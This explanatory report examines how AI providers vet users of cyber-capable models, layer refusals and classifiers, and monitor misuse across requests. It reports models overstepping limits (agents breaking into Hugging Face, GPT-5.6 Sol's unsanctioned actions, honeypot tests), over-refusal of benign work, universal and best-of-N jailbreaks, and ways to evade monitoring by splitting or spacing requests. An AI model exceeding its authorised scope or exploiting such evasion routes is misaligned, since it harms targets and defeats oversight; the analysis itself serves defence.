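For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also requires customers to list the network addresses from which their programs will send requests. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* states that the company's servers reject requests from any other address, even with a valid key, so a thief could not use a copied key from home. A dishonest employee, or a thief who has broken into the firm's network, could still send requests from an approved address. The list does not cover people who sign in through a web page. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a separate, optional list for organisations that use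 ChatGPT.

Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access focus more on the people and machines inside the customer's organisation, with background checks and company-controlled devices, while OpenAI's focus more on the route by which a request arrives. OpenAI can verify the network address of each request, whereas Anthropic has no comparable way to confirm that a background check took place. If it did take place, though, it might keep out a dishonest employee who would pass OpenAI's network check.

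### What a provider checks and what it takes on trust

A provider can check some of an applicant's claims against a source the applicant does not control. Anthropic can compare a passport photograph with a selfie, find a company in a public register, or look up a certificate in the issuer's directory. It asks applicants to link to such sources, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's name. Customers who use Claude through a cloud company must run a command inside their cloud account to prove that they administer it.

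Software can enforce other requirements after approval. Anthropic's console counts users, and a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's conditions. These controls do not depend on the customer's honesty, but cover only what passes through the provider's own systems.

The provider relies on the customer's word for much of the rest. Anthropic asks organisations to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing traffic. A company that attests falsely could lose its access and, if the falsehood became public, its reputation. That risk gives an established bank a good reason to tell the truth, but it matters less to a company set up only to get access.

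Reviewers can only partly verify redacted test reports. They can judge whether a report looks like professional work, but with the client's name blacked out, they cannot ask the client whether the test took place. A patient, well-funded group could probably build a front company that passes vetting, since it could acquire registration, a website and certified staff as any real firm does. This would take about a year and leave real people's names on file, which should deter opportunists but probably not a state intelligence service.

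Permission to test each system is the most important claim that providers take on trust. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it does not ask them to submit each approval. The vetting happens once, while a testing firm's authority changes with every contract. A firm hired by one hospital may legally attack that hospital's network, but it commits a crime if it attacks another hospital's network without permission, even though the same testers would be using the same verified accounts to send much the same requests.

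A provider could in principle ask for proof that the owner of each target has agreed to the test. A website's owner might place a code from the provider on the site, much as cloud customers already prove control of their accounts by running a command. Every test would then need this step, which could be a problem for clients who tell as few colleagues as possible because they want to find out whether their staff will notice an attack. The check also wouldn't help with public source code, which anyone can copy.

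The maintainer and the thief can both apply for Defense Access as individuals, and both can show a genuine passport. Anthropic also asks about their security work, and the maintainer can link to years of public contributions to the file-transfer program. If the thief has no such history, a careful reviewer has grounds to refuse. But a thief who is also a respected security researcher could pass. Identity verification would not prevent that thief's first misuse, but the provider, and perhaps the police, would know whom to look for afterwards.

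### Why a verified account does not settle who is typing

Even perfect vetting would establish only who opened an account. Each later request is tied to that account by credentials, which other people can obtain.

When a customer's program uses a model, the proof of identity is often an API key, a long string of characters that the program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use it. Programmers sometimes publish code with their keys in it by accident, and intruders look for keys on machines they break into. Anthropic makes members of Defense Access replace their keys at least every seven days. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the week, the thief has three and a half days on average before the key stops working. That is much better than a key that never expires, but OpenAI's agents spent less time than that inside Hugging Face's systems in July.

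From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow such keys. In Anthropic's own console, the two upper tiers already require administrators to turn them off. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which the customer's computing platform confirms a program's identity when it runs. The program then receives a temporary credential, so there is no lasting key for a programmer to publish by mistake.

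People who sign in by hand can lose their passwords to phishing, in which a false sign-in page collects whatever the victim types. A one-time code sent by text message is only a partial defence, because an attacker can collect the code through the same page and use it immediately. Phishing-resistant methods replace the code with a cryptographic exchange that works only with the real site. The strongest common form is a hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps. OpenAI requires one for individual members of Daybreak Blue, and says it also turns off their passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery. A stolen password is then useless, but malicious software on the member's computer could still send requests after the member has signed in. Anthropic's device rules address this by barring the upper tiers from machines that the organisation does not control.

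Account sharing is harder to prevent, since the account holder is cooperating. A tester may lend a signed-in laptop to an unvetted colleague. Limits on the number of users make it easier to notice when access spreads through a company, and single sign-on ties each session to a named employee. Anthropic also says organisations in the upper tiers may add only people from the team in their application. However, it asks in-house and government red teams for the team's name, lead and approximate headcount, and the customer's administrator picks the members. OpenAI likewise says it may verify enterprise customers as organisations, without checking each employee's identity.

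For large customers, the provider knows much more about the organisation than about the individual users. It has to rely on the organisation to know its own staff, remove access for those who leave and identify who was using the model if something goes wrong. A well-run bank can probably do all of this. In Defense Access, the provider may know even less about them, because there is no default limit on the number of users and everyone in an organisation on a Team plan gets access automatically.

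If a hospital hires outside testers and gives them accounts under its own approval, Anthropic will have reviewed the hospital but not the testers. Anthropic therefore requires the testing firm to apply in its own name. This works only if the hospital follows the rule, and an outside tester with a hospital email address may look much like an employee.

Many organisations use a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic requires these customers to link their cloud accounts to a verified Anthropic account before the special access will work there. Customers who use Daybreak through Amazon also need OpenAI's approval. The developer still decides which organisations get access, but it relies on the cloud company's systems for evidence of who is using each account. Anthropic will not offer Specialized Access through third-party platforms,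 such as coding tools that run on Claude.

An approved customer could also resell its access by running a program that forwards other people's requests through its account. The provider would then receive requests from a verified organisation at an approved address, with no direct sign that they started elsewhere. OpenAI forbids this kind of resale and forwarding, and restricts Daybreak to internal work. The ban gives OpenAI grounds to close the account, but it must first discover the resale. A sudden variety of targets and working hours might reveal a careless reseller.

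### Products built on the model

A company can also share a model's abilities openly, by building a product on it. A security vendor might sell a scanner that sends each customer's code to Claude. Anthropic would have vetted the vendor, but the vendor may know its customers only by their credit cards. If customers could type their own instructions to Claude, each would have much the same abilities as the vendor.

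Anthropic separates such arrangements by how much control the end customer has. In a managed service, like the one the small testing firm registered, customers never interact with the model. In a constrained product, they use a product built on the model but cannot direct the model or read its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for constrained products within Defense Access. Products that give customers more control than this count as unconstrained, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for them. A vendor that serves customers without explicit approval can lose its place in the programme.

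The constrained product resembles the sale of finished results, and a thief could misuse it in the same limited way. A provider therefore needs to know less about the users of a narrower tool. Anthropic sells a similar product. In August 2026, it began letting Enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its tool for scanning code and suggesting repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

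In June, OpenAI started a separate partner programme that lets approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. Ordinary members of Daybreak may not do this.

### The use of Mythos Preview through a contractor

The best-known failure of these controls is the Discord group's use of Claude Mythos Preview. The group reportedly began using the model on the day Glasswing opened, through a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. When that story appeared on April 23, more than two weeks after the launch, the group reportedly still had access and had used the model throughout.

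The unauthorized access came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so closer scrutiny of Glasswing's partners would not have helped. A developer needs contractors to test and improve its models, and those contractors may need access before any customer gets it. The developer therefore has to apply its rules on devices, named users and expiring credentials as strictly to suppliers as to customers. Anthropic's current rules for customers might have made such access harder, but they would not necessarily have stopped a contractor who had a real account and a permitted machine.

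The length of the access is at least as worrying as the way the group got in. In its statement, Anthropic did not say whether its own monitoring had noticed anything before it received the report. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, so there may have been little for a monitor to notice. David Lindner of Contrast Security inferred that China must already have got in too, though Lindner's only evidence was how easily a chat group had done it. Still, a spy would have had more reason than the Discord group to keep the access secret.

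The incident is weak evidence about how often outsiders get into such programmes. It became public because someone told a journalist, which a careful intruder would not do. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their requirements since April. From June 1, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive security models to adopt phishing-resistant sign-in, and it later extended stricter rules to all individual members.

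### What honest users pay

Vetting delays the legitimate users these programmes were built for as well as impostors. A testing firm with a contract that starts on Monday cannot wait two weeks or more for Red Team Access and another week for permission to serve the client. It will have to use the public models or an open-weight model that requires no application. Incident response is even more urgent. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for a review, but a company that applies after discovering an intruder may spend those two days waiting.

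Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, but not for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says that a few individuals have Daybreak Red as an exception. They are excluded because an individual has no employer to run background checks, manage devices or take responsibility for misuse. This shuts out some very capable people, since a lone researcher can find serious flaws that a company's own team has missed. Some could form a company, but a new company without a credential in its own name would have to wait a year and find a second certified tester.

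The gap has widened for OpenAI's individual users with newer models. For example, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but users with only individual Blue access get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals must also have a paid plan and a hardware key, and existing members had until October 1 to comply. Users who lose all their sign-in devices and recovery keys may be unable to get back into their accounts. OpenAI has good reason to be this strict, because attackers could use an easier recovery process to steal accounts.

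Approved users still face interruptions. Anthropic warns its approved users that its filters may block work that their tier allows. OpenAI's onboarding guide has a long section on requests that fail because someone used the wrong project, key or setting. Large companies have administrators who can fix these errors, but at a small firm the job probably falls to one of the testers.

The delays and paperwork of vetting also affect competition between security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these companies' advantage came largely from skilled staff, data and infrastructure before 2026, but now depends partly on which models they can use. A vendor that waits months for approval may lose customers to an approved competitor with weaker staff. The large companies that joined first had a head start, and they can also handle the paperwork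 more easily.

Many defenders were already running into high refusal rates before OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The tiers have helped defenders who qualify for the upper ones. The Vanguard USA, relaying TechCrunch, reports that some researchers still find Blue too restrictive and say it puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Attackers can use those models without applying for access, though how serious the disadvantage is depends on how far the models lag behind OpenAI's.

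## What do approved users get, and how well do the blocks hold for everyone else?

Providers can give approved users more than the public gets either by running one model behind different safeguards or by training a second model for approved users only. Anthropic uses the first method for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI uses the first method for Daybreak Blue and adds the second for Daybreak Red, with models such as GPT-6 Cyber.

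### One model or two

Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos class, uses the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with blocks on some high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology. Axios reported at the launch that blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get some help, but not from the model whose abilities worried Anthropic. Mythos 5 also has blocks, and the number an approved user encounters depends on their access tier.

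With this method, a provider can change what a customer gets without retraining the model. If Anthropic approves the maintainer of the file-transfer program for Defense Access, it only has to apply a different set of blocks to that account. But the public also uses the full-strength model, so anyone who gets past the safeguards has access to its full ability.

GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra with further training in finding vulnerabilities, testing how attackers could exploit them and developing fixes. OpenAI's tests of the previous generation show why it trains a separate model. In August, it measured how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards. With Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters around the model, Sol completed only 2.0%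 because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

Retraining can also change a model's skills. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-6 Cyber seems to be a clearer improvement. It beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those Astra didn't refuse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

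Under both methods, the public model still has the dangerous ability. OpenAI sells Astra widely, and with its safeguards loosened, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write exploits for them. Training GPT-6 Cyber separately gave approved users a better tool, but OpenAI still needs safeguards to stop everyone else from using Astra in the same way.

### What happens to one request

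Suppose the maintainer has no special approval and asks Astra to combine two flaws in the file-transfer program into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers that could stop this request.

The first is the model's own training. OpenAI trained Astra on examples of requests to decline, including some written to trick it, so Astra may refuse a request. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting that makes the model refuse most dual-use security work.

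If Astra starts to answer, blocking classifiers check the conversation. Some of them examine activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it produces text. When the activations resemble patterns that precede harmful answers, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

A fast classifier also sorts every conversation by topic. If the topic is cybersecurity or dangerous biology, it passes the conversation to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The safety reasoner compares the answer with a list of threat categories and blocks the answer if the risk is too high. For users outside OpenAI's trusted access programme, the block covers combining exploits and searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale, so the maintainer and the thief would probably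 both get nothing for the same request, even if Astra were willing to answer.

OpenAI's tests suggest that the filters and the trained refusals stop different kinds of work. Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit (code that shows a flaw is real), and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks for red teams. The filters were evidently stopping most of this work, since Astra did it once OpenAI loosened them. But even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the advanced requests that Sol had refused.

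As in a sandbox, the layers need to fail independently. If the model's refusals and the filters each miss one attack in ten, independent failures would let one in a hundred past both, while failures that always coincide would let through one in ten. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

### Anthropic's test of its tiers

In October, Anthropic published a test of how much its safeguards block at different tiers. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards, for 50 trials per set. Help Net Security reported the results. The last column shows a 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range for the true success rate.

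| Access | Trials blocked | Trials that succeeded | 95% interval for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0 to 7% |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 | 3 to 19% |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 | 54 to 79% |

Without safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The rate was practically the same with Red Team access, at 68%, but fell to 8% with Defense Access and to zero for users without approval. These drops are far too large to be chance, so the tiers give users very different abilities on tasks like these.

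The exact rates are less certain. The intervals treat the 50 trials as independent, but the five attempts at each challenge share a target and probably much of their wording. If all five always ended the same way, the 50 trials would be no more informative than ten, and zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The real uncertainty probably lies between that case and full independence.

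If all four successes under Defense Access came from one challenge, the safeguards have a gap for one kind of operation and may be solid elsewhere. Anthropic could fix that gap by retraining a classifier on that kind of operation. If the successes came from four different challenges, the safeguards sometimes miss many kinds of operation, which would be harder to fix.

Even a low success rate may be enough for someone who can keep trying. At 8% per attempt, a user has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts, if the attempts are independent and the provider doesn't step in. Retries helped Astra when the testing firm Irregular ran the same benchmark, as its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes. OpenAI reports that Astra's average success rate was 59%, but that it solved nine of the ten challenges at least once. In ordinary use, a long series of blocked attempts might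 lead the provider to investigate the account.

The benchmark is also a weak substitute for a determined attacker because its ten challenges stayed the same. A real attacker would change a blocked request and try again. The safeguards stopped every unapproved trial at the first prompt, so the opening instructions must have been enough to identify the task as an attack. The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop people who openly ask for help with an attack, probably including many careless criminals.

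In the test, Red Team Access safeguards did almost nothing to stop a multi-stage attack, as Anthropic intended. The tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, but these evidently did not come up in the ten challenges. For actions the tier allows, Anthropic has to rely on vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. ETV Bharat reports that the results gave Anthropic confidence that it could safely share advanced abilities with more defenders. The results support this for Defense Access, but for Red Team Access they show only that approved testers can do their work.

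### Tests by people trying to get through

Tests by specialists who try to defeat the safeguards provide better evidence about determined attackers. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak got the model to produce prohibited content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns.

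Since then, OpenAI has added classifiers for GPT-5.6 that examine the model's activations, and for Astra it has concentrated on the model's own refusals. In a test on prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The test covered the model without its filters, so the full system should stop more. The comparison probably favours Astra, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

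Four private organisations also tried to break Astra's safeguards before its release. They had more information than an ordinary attacker, including which layer had blocked each request. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though they may have found narrower weaknesses. To meet the criteria, a jailbreak must unlock substantial prohibited help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. It expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find.

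This aim seems realistic. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested. That much extra effort could put jailbreaks beyond most individual criminals, but a well-funded group can pay experts to develop one and use it many times before the provider notices.

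The evidence on the newest safeguards is less independent than the evidence on GPT-5.5. OpenAI set the terms of its work with the four organisations and judged their findings by its own criteria. It is encouraging that they found no serious jailbreak despite having privileged access, but this would be stronger evidence if an outside body had set the criteria and published the results.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits of authorised scope

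OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, the same level as Astra and higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was rated High. A model is rated Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of these were previously unknown. The work cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA, or roughly $1,300 per vulnerability. At that price, many criminal groups could afford to look for flaws if they had access to the model.

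Daybreak Red customers get this ability with few refusals, so a mistake by the model could do serious damage. OpenAI tested for one kind of mistake, attacking something outside the task. It adapted difficult tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its models had been attempting when they broke into Hugging Face, and added a honeypot, a tempting target that the model had no permission to attack. Without a deployment safety prompt, which gives extra instructions to respect limits, GPT-6 Cyber left the honeypot alone in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This reduced the failure rate from about one test in 18 to one in 1,400. With the prompt, GPT-6 Cyber left the honeypot alone in 100% of tests.

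That is a large improvement, though GPT-6 Cyber may have been unusually well prepared for the test. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that its training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so the honeypot tasks may have looked familiar. OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card warning that observing no failures in one setting does not establish reliability in others. If the rate carried over, a customer running 10,000 tasks similar to the honeypots could expect about seven failures. Ordinary tasks should lead to fewer.

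These tests also assume that someone has defined the scope clearly. A model that follows limits well can still go too far if the user leaves one out. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but it took two unsanctioned actions outside it, one of which involved an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. According to OpenAI, the institute had not told its agents how they could and could not use the open internet, and said this may have contributed.

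The more serious problem is that the user may have no right to set the scope. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying "within the scope that researchers set". In the honeypot test, OpenAI set the scope and owned the targets, so staying in scope was the same as behaving lawfully. But a dishonest tester could give the model a hospital's network address and claim the hospital had agreed to a test. The model could then stay in scope by attacking only that network and still help commit a crime.

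A model might notice signs that the permission is false, such as instructions to hide the work from the hospital's staff, but real clients sometimes want secrecy too. The 99.93% figure is therefore evidence that a model is unlikely to go beyond its instructions. It doesn't measure the risk from malicious users, because a model can do harm by following their instructions.

### Honest work that gets blocked

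CyScenarioBench contains only attacks, so a filter that blocked every request would also have stopped all 50 unapproved trials. To judge a filter, a provider also has to measure its false positives, the legitimate work it blocks. In June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of its Mythos-class models' cyber abilities and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It said that making safeguards both strong and precise was a major challenge.

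Anthropic gave up some precision in the safeguards on its public models. In October, it said that these safeguards "block most cyber work" and that it was still trying to reduce false positives in secure coding. Because Anthropic intends to block much of this work, a maintainer who cannot validate an exploit may be blocked by design rather than by mistake, and loses the same help in either case.

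OpenAI's default safeguards also block a lot of defensive work. Without Daybreak Blue, Astra completed so few of the exploit-writing tasks that the public version is nearly useless to a defender who needs to prove a flaw is real. Astra left a few tasks unfinished even with Blue, which may be partly due to the model's limits rather than blocks.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI warns that its systems may stop tasks that do not appear directly related to cybersecurity, or tasks in which an agent runs for a long time. Long tasks are at greater risk because each step gives the filters another chance to make a mistake. If a filter had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly stopping each step, a 1,000-step task would have a 63% chance of being interrupted.

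False positives can be especially disruptive to incident response, because defenders often need to examine material from a real attack, as Hugging Face's staff found after the July intrusion. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a user whose request was wrongly blocked may still get an adequate answer. This helps less when the task needs the stronger model.

The clearest measured rate comes from biology, where SecureBio tested Astra's protected version on harmful and benign requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it let through about half as many. It also refused more of the benign requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. OpenAI says these figures count answers that avoid the question as well as outright blocks.

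Blocking 4.7% of benign requests can produce many mistakes, because most users are honest. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and a filter performs as one did in SecureBio's test. It would block about 83 harmful requests and about 4,700 benign ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. The true proportion of harmful requests could be higher or lower, and cybersecurity filters may have different error rates. But unless misuse is common, a single block is weak evidence against a user, and a provider that closed accounts after one block would mostly close those of honest users.

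## How does a provider detect misuse spread over many requests?

Blocking classifiers mostly judge one conversation at a time, so an attacker can try to get past them by splitting an attack into pieces that look harmless. A thief who wants a hospital's patient records might ask a model for a script that lists the machines on a network, then for the known flaws in an old web server, then for help with a login script that keeps failing, and finally for a faster way to copy a large database. A hospital administrator might send any one of these requests on an ordinary day, but the whole series, directed at one network in that order, looks like a break-in.

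Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real operations that spread misuse over many requests. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy European goods through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, bypassing trade controls. Most of the work was asking for prices, drafting tender documents and looking up suppliers, requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". The manager revealed the purpose only in briefings to a director, which Claude helped write. In another case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

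Some attacks on the safeguards themselves are also detectable only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for analysing prompts together.

Cross-request monitoring is the analysis of requests over time and across accounts to find patterns that no single request shows. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff quoted in The Stack, says that anomalous activity is much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour, and that OpenAI has reached the same conclusion.

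### From a log entry to a ban

Monitoring starts with a log of prompts and answers, along with details such as the time, account and network address. An agent's log is especially informative because the model needs the result of each command to choose the next one. Even if the user runs the agent on a private laptop, the commands and most of their results pass through the provider's servers. For its Mythos-class models, Anthropic requires the log to be kept for 30 days, though it now lets some customers store it themselves.

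Software then analyses a rolling window of recent activity. Anthropic does not disclose the window's length, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that this length affects what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. An attacker who took ten steps, one every four days, would need 36 days, so even a 30-day window would never contain all ten. But an attacker who waits risks the hospital repairing the server or changing its passwords.

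The provider also has to work out which accounts belong together, because the thief could send each request from a different one. Shared payment cards, network addresses, sign-up times or wording can suggest a link. When Anthropic finds accounts that seem to belong to a proxy service (a middleman that passes on other people's requests), it tries to trace them to one organisation instead of banning them one by one. After it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts in a campaign it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Linking accounts can also reveal misuse that isn't visible in most of them. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a freelance team building software for armed drones, and eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work.

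Links between requests can also be misleading. Students on a university network may share an IP address without knowing each other, and one account may serve many people. Anthropic found that an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who attributed all of that account's requests to one person would have been wrong.

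If the combined activity looks suspicious enough, the software raises a flag. At Anthropic, a small set of approved reviewers can then read the conversations, although some business customers now review their own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that human review is still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives.

The provider can then warn a user who seems to have made a mistake, restrict the account or close it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company may block an answer, send the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement, and it considers severity and repeated behaviour. Anthropic can require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that don't provide it.

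Banned users may soon return. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus. An investigation then uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic still bans related accounts as it finds them, which makes the platform more expensive to run but has not shut it down.

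Detection across many requests can also be too slow. One criminal group used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. For customers who store their own logs, Anthropic's software runs occasional 15-minute scans of the data, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The customer's security team should then respond to a flag within seven days, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. A response within a week may be soon enough to cut short an espionage campaign that runs for months, but it is far too slow to prevent a three-hour attack, so the provider still needs filters that act while the model is answering.

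### The operation against roughly 50 organisations

AI companies publish threat reports on some of the cases they find. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of the broadest operations, which Anthropic labels GTG-10007, the operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive operations.

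The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, including schools, energy companies, banks and government agencies. It took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The operators often gave a job to a lead agent, which divided it among many others working in parallel. They also kept files of targets, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that a new session could continue from the last. Thirteen agents collected public documents on a schedule, unsupervised. Separately, the operators used Claude to take security products apart and look for unknown flaws. A legitimate researcher would have sent much the same requests, but this group was also trying to break into government networks through the same kinds of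 product.

Dividing the work among agents scatters the evidence, but the group's files may help connect some of it. A model can use a list of targets only if someone loads the list into it, so the group's records probably passed through Anthropic's servers repeatedly. A monitor that recognised a file could link two sessions months apart if it had kept some trace of the earlier one.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity. It doesn't say how it discovered the group, when the operation began or how long it ran. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month, so the operation evidently lasted for weeks at least. Without a starting date, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic caught the group early or after most of the damage was done.

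Anthropic is more forthcoming about how some other cases came to light.

| Operation | First sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Suspicious activity that Anthropic detected | An investigation that confirmed a handful of successful intrusions |
| Platform giving virologists covert access | A blocked request | Bans; the operator returned within days |
| Pro-Russian propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic | A tip from outside investigators | Removal of the account and its organisation; new automated detection |
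| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | Existing investigations into influence operations in the region | Bans; new automated detection |
| Drone software from a freelance team with Russian ties | Internal investigations into suspected weapons work | Bans |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes the 2025 espionage case and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The radio case reveals the most about the limits of monitoring. The operator had been producing propaganda daily, but Anthropic identified the network only after investigators from the All Eyes on Wagner project told it where to look. Anthropic stopped other operations only after criminals had used one stolen API key for about three weeks and a political hacker had run a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, blending in with the key owners'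 normal traffic.

These reports describe only misuse that a company caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Readers therefore can't use the reports to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it Anthropic finds.

Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse cases in the September report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is reassuring, and stronger safeguards probably explain part of it. For example, Anthropic's filters limited a researcher planning risky bird flu experiments to two of its weakest models. But the report would also leave out any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect on its strongest models.

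### Why most flags can be wrong

When misuse is rare, most flagged accounts can belong to honest users, just as most blocked requests can come from them. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, since no provider publishes the real ones.

| | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts | Share that are malicious |
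|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 9,999 | about 9% |
| Also flagged by a second, independent check | about 900 | about 100 | about 90% |

Roughly ten of every eleven flags are wrong, because honest accounts far outnumber malicious ones. If each flag took half an hour to review, the 10,949 flags would take one person about 5,500 hours, or three years of work. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones, as Anthropic's staff did with some warnings about training environments.

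The last row adds a second check on the accounts the detector flags. It correctly flags 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. This removes nearly all the false flags but also clears some malicious accounts, so the two checks together miss about 98 malicious accounts, compared with 50 for the detector alone.

This improvement depends on the second check making its mistakes independently of the first, which is hard to arrange. Penetration testers, for example, do work that looks like an attack, so a detector will wrongly flag many of them. A second check that reads the same log will probably flag them for the same reason. Suppose testers make up a fifth of the falsely flagged accounts, and the second check wrongly confirms the flags on half of them instead of 1%. About 1,080 honest accounts would then remain on the list, and only about 46% of the flags would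 be right. Using a different model for the second check may not help much if both models were trained on similar examples. A human reviewer who first reads the software's explanation isn't fully independent either.

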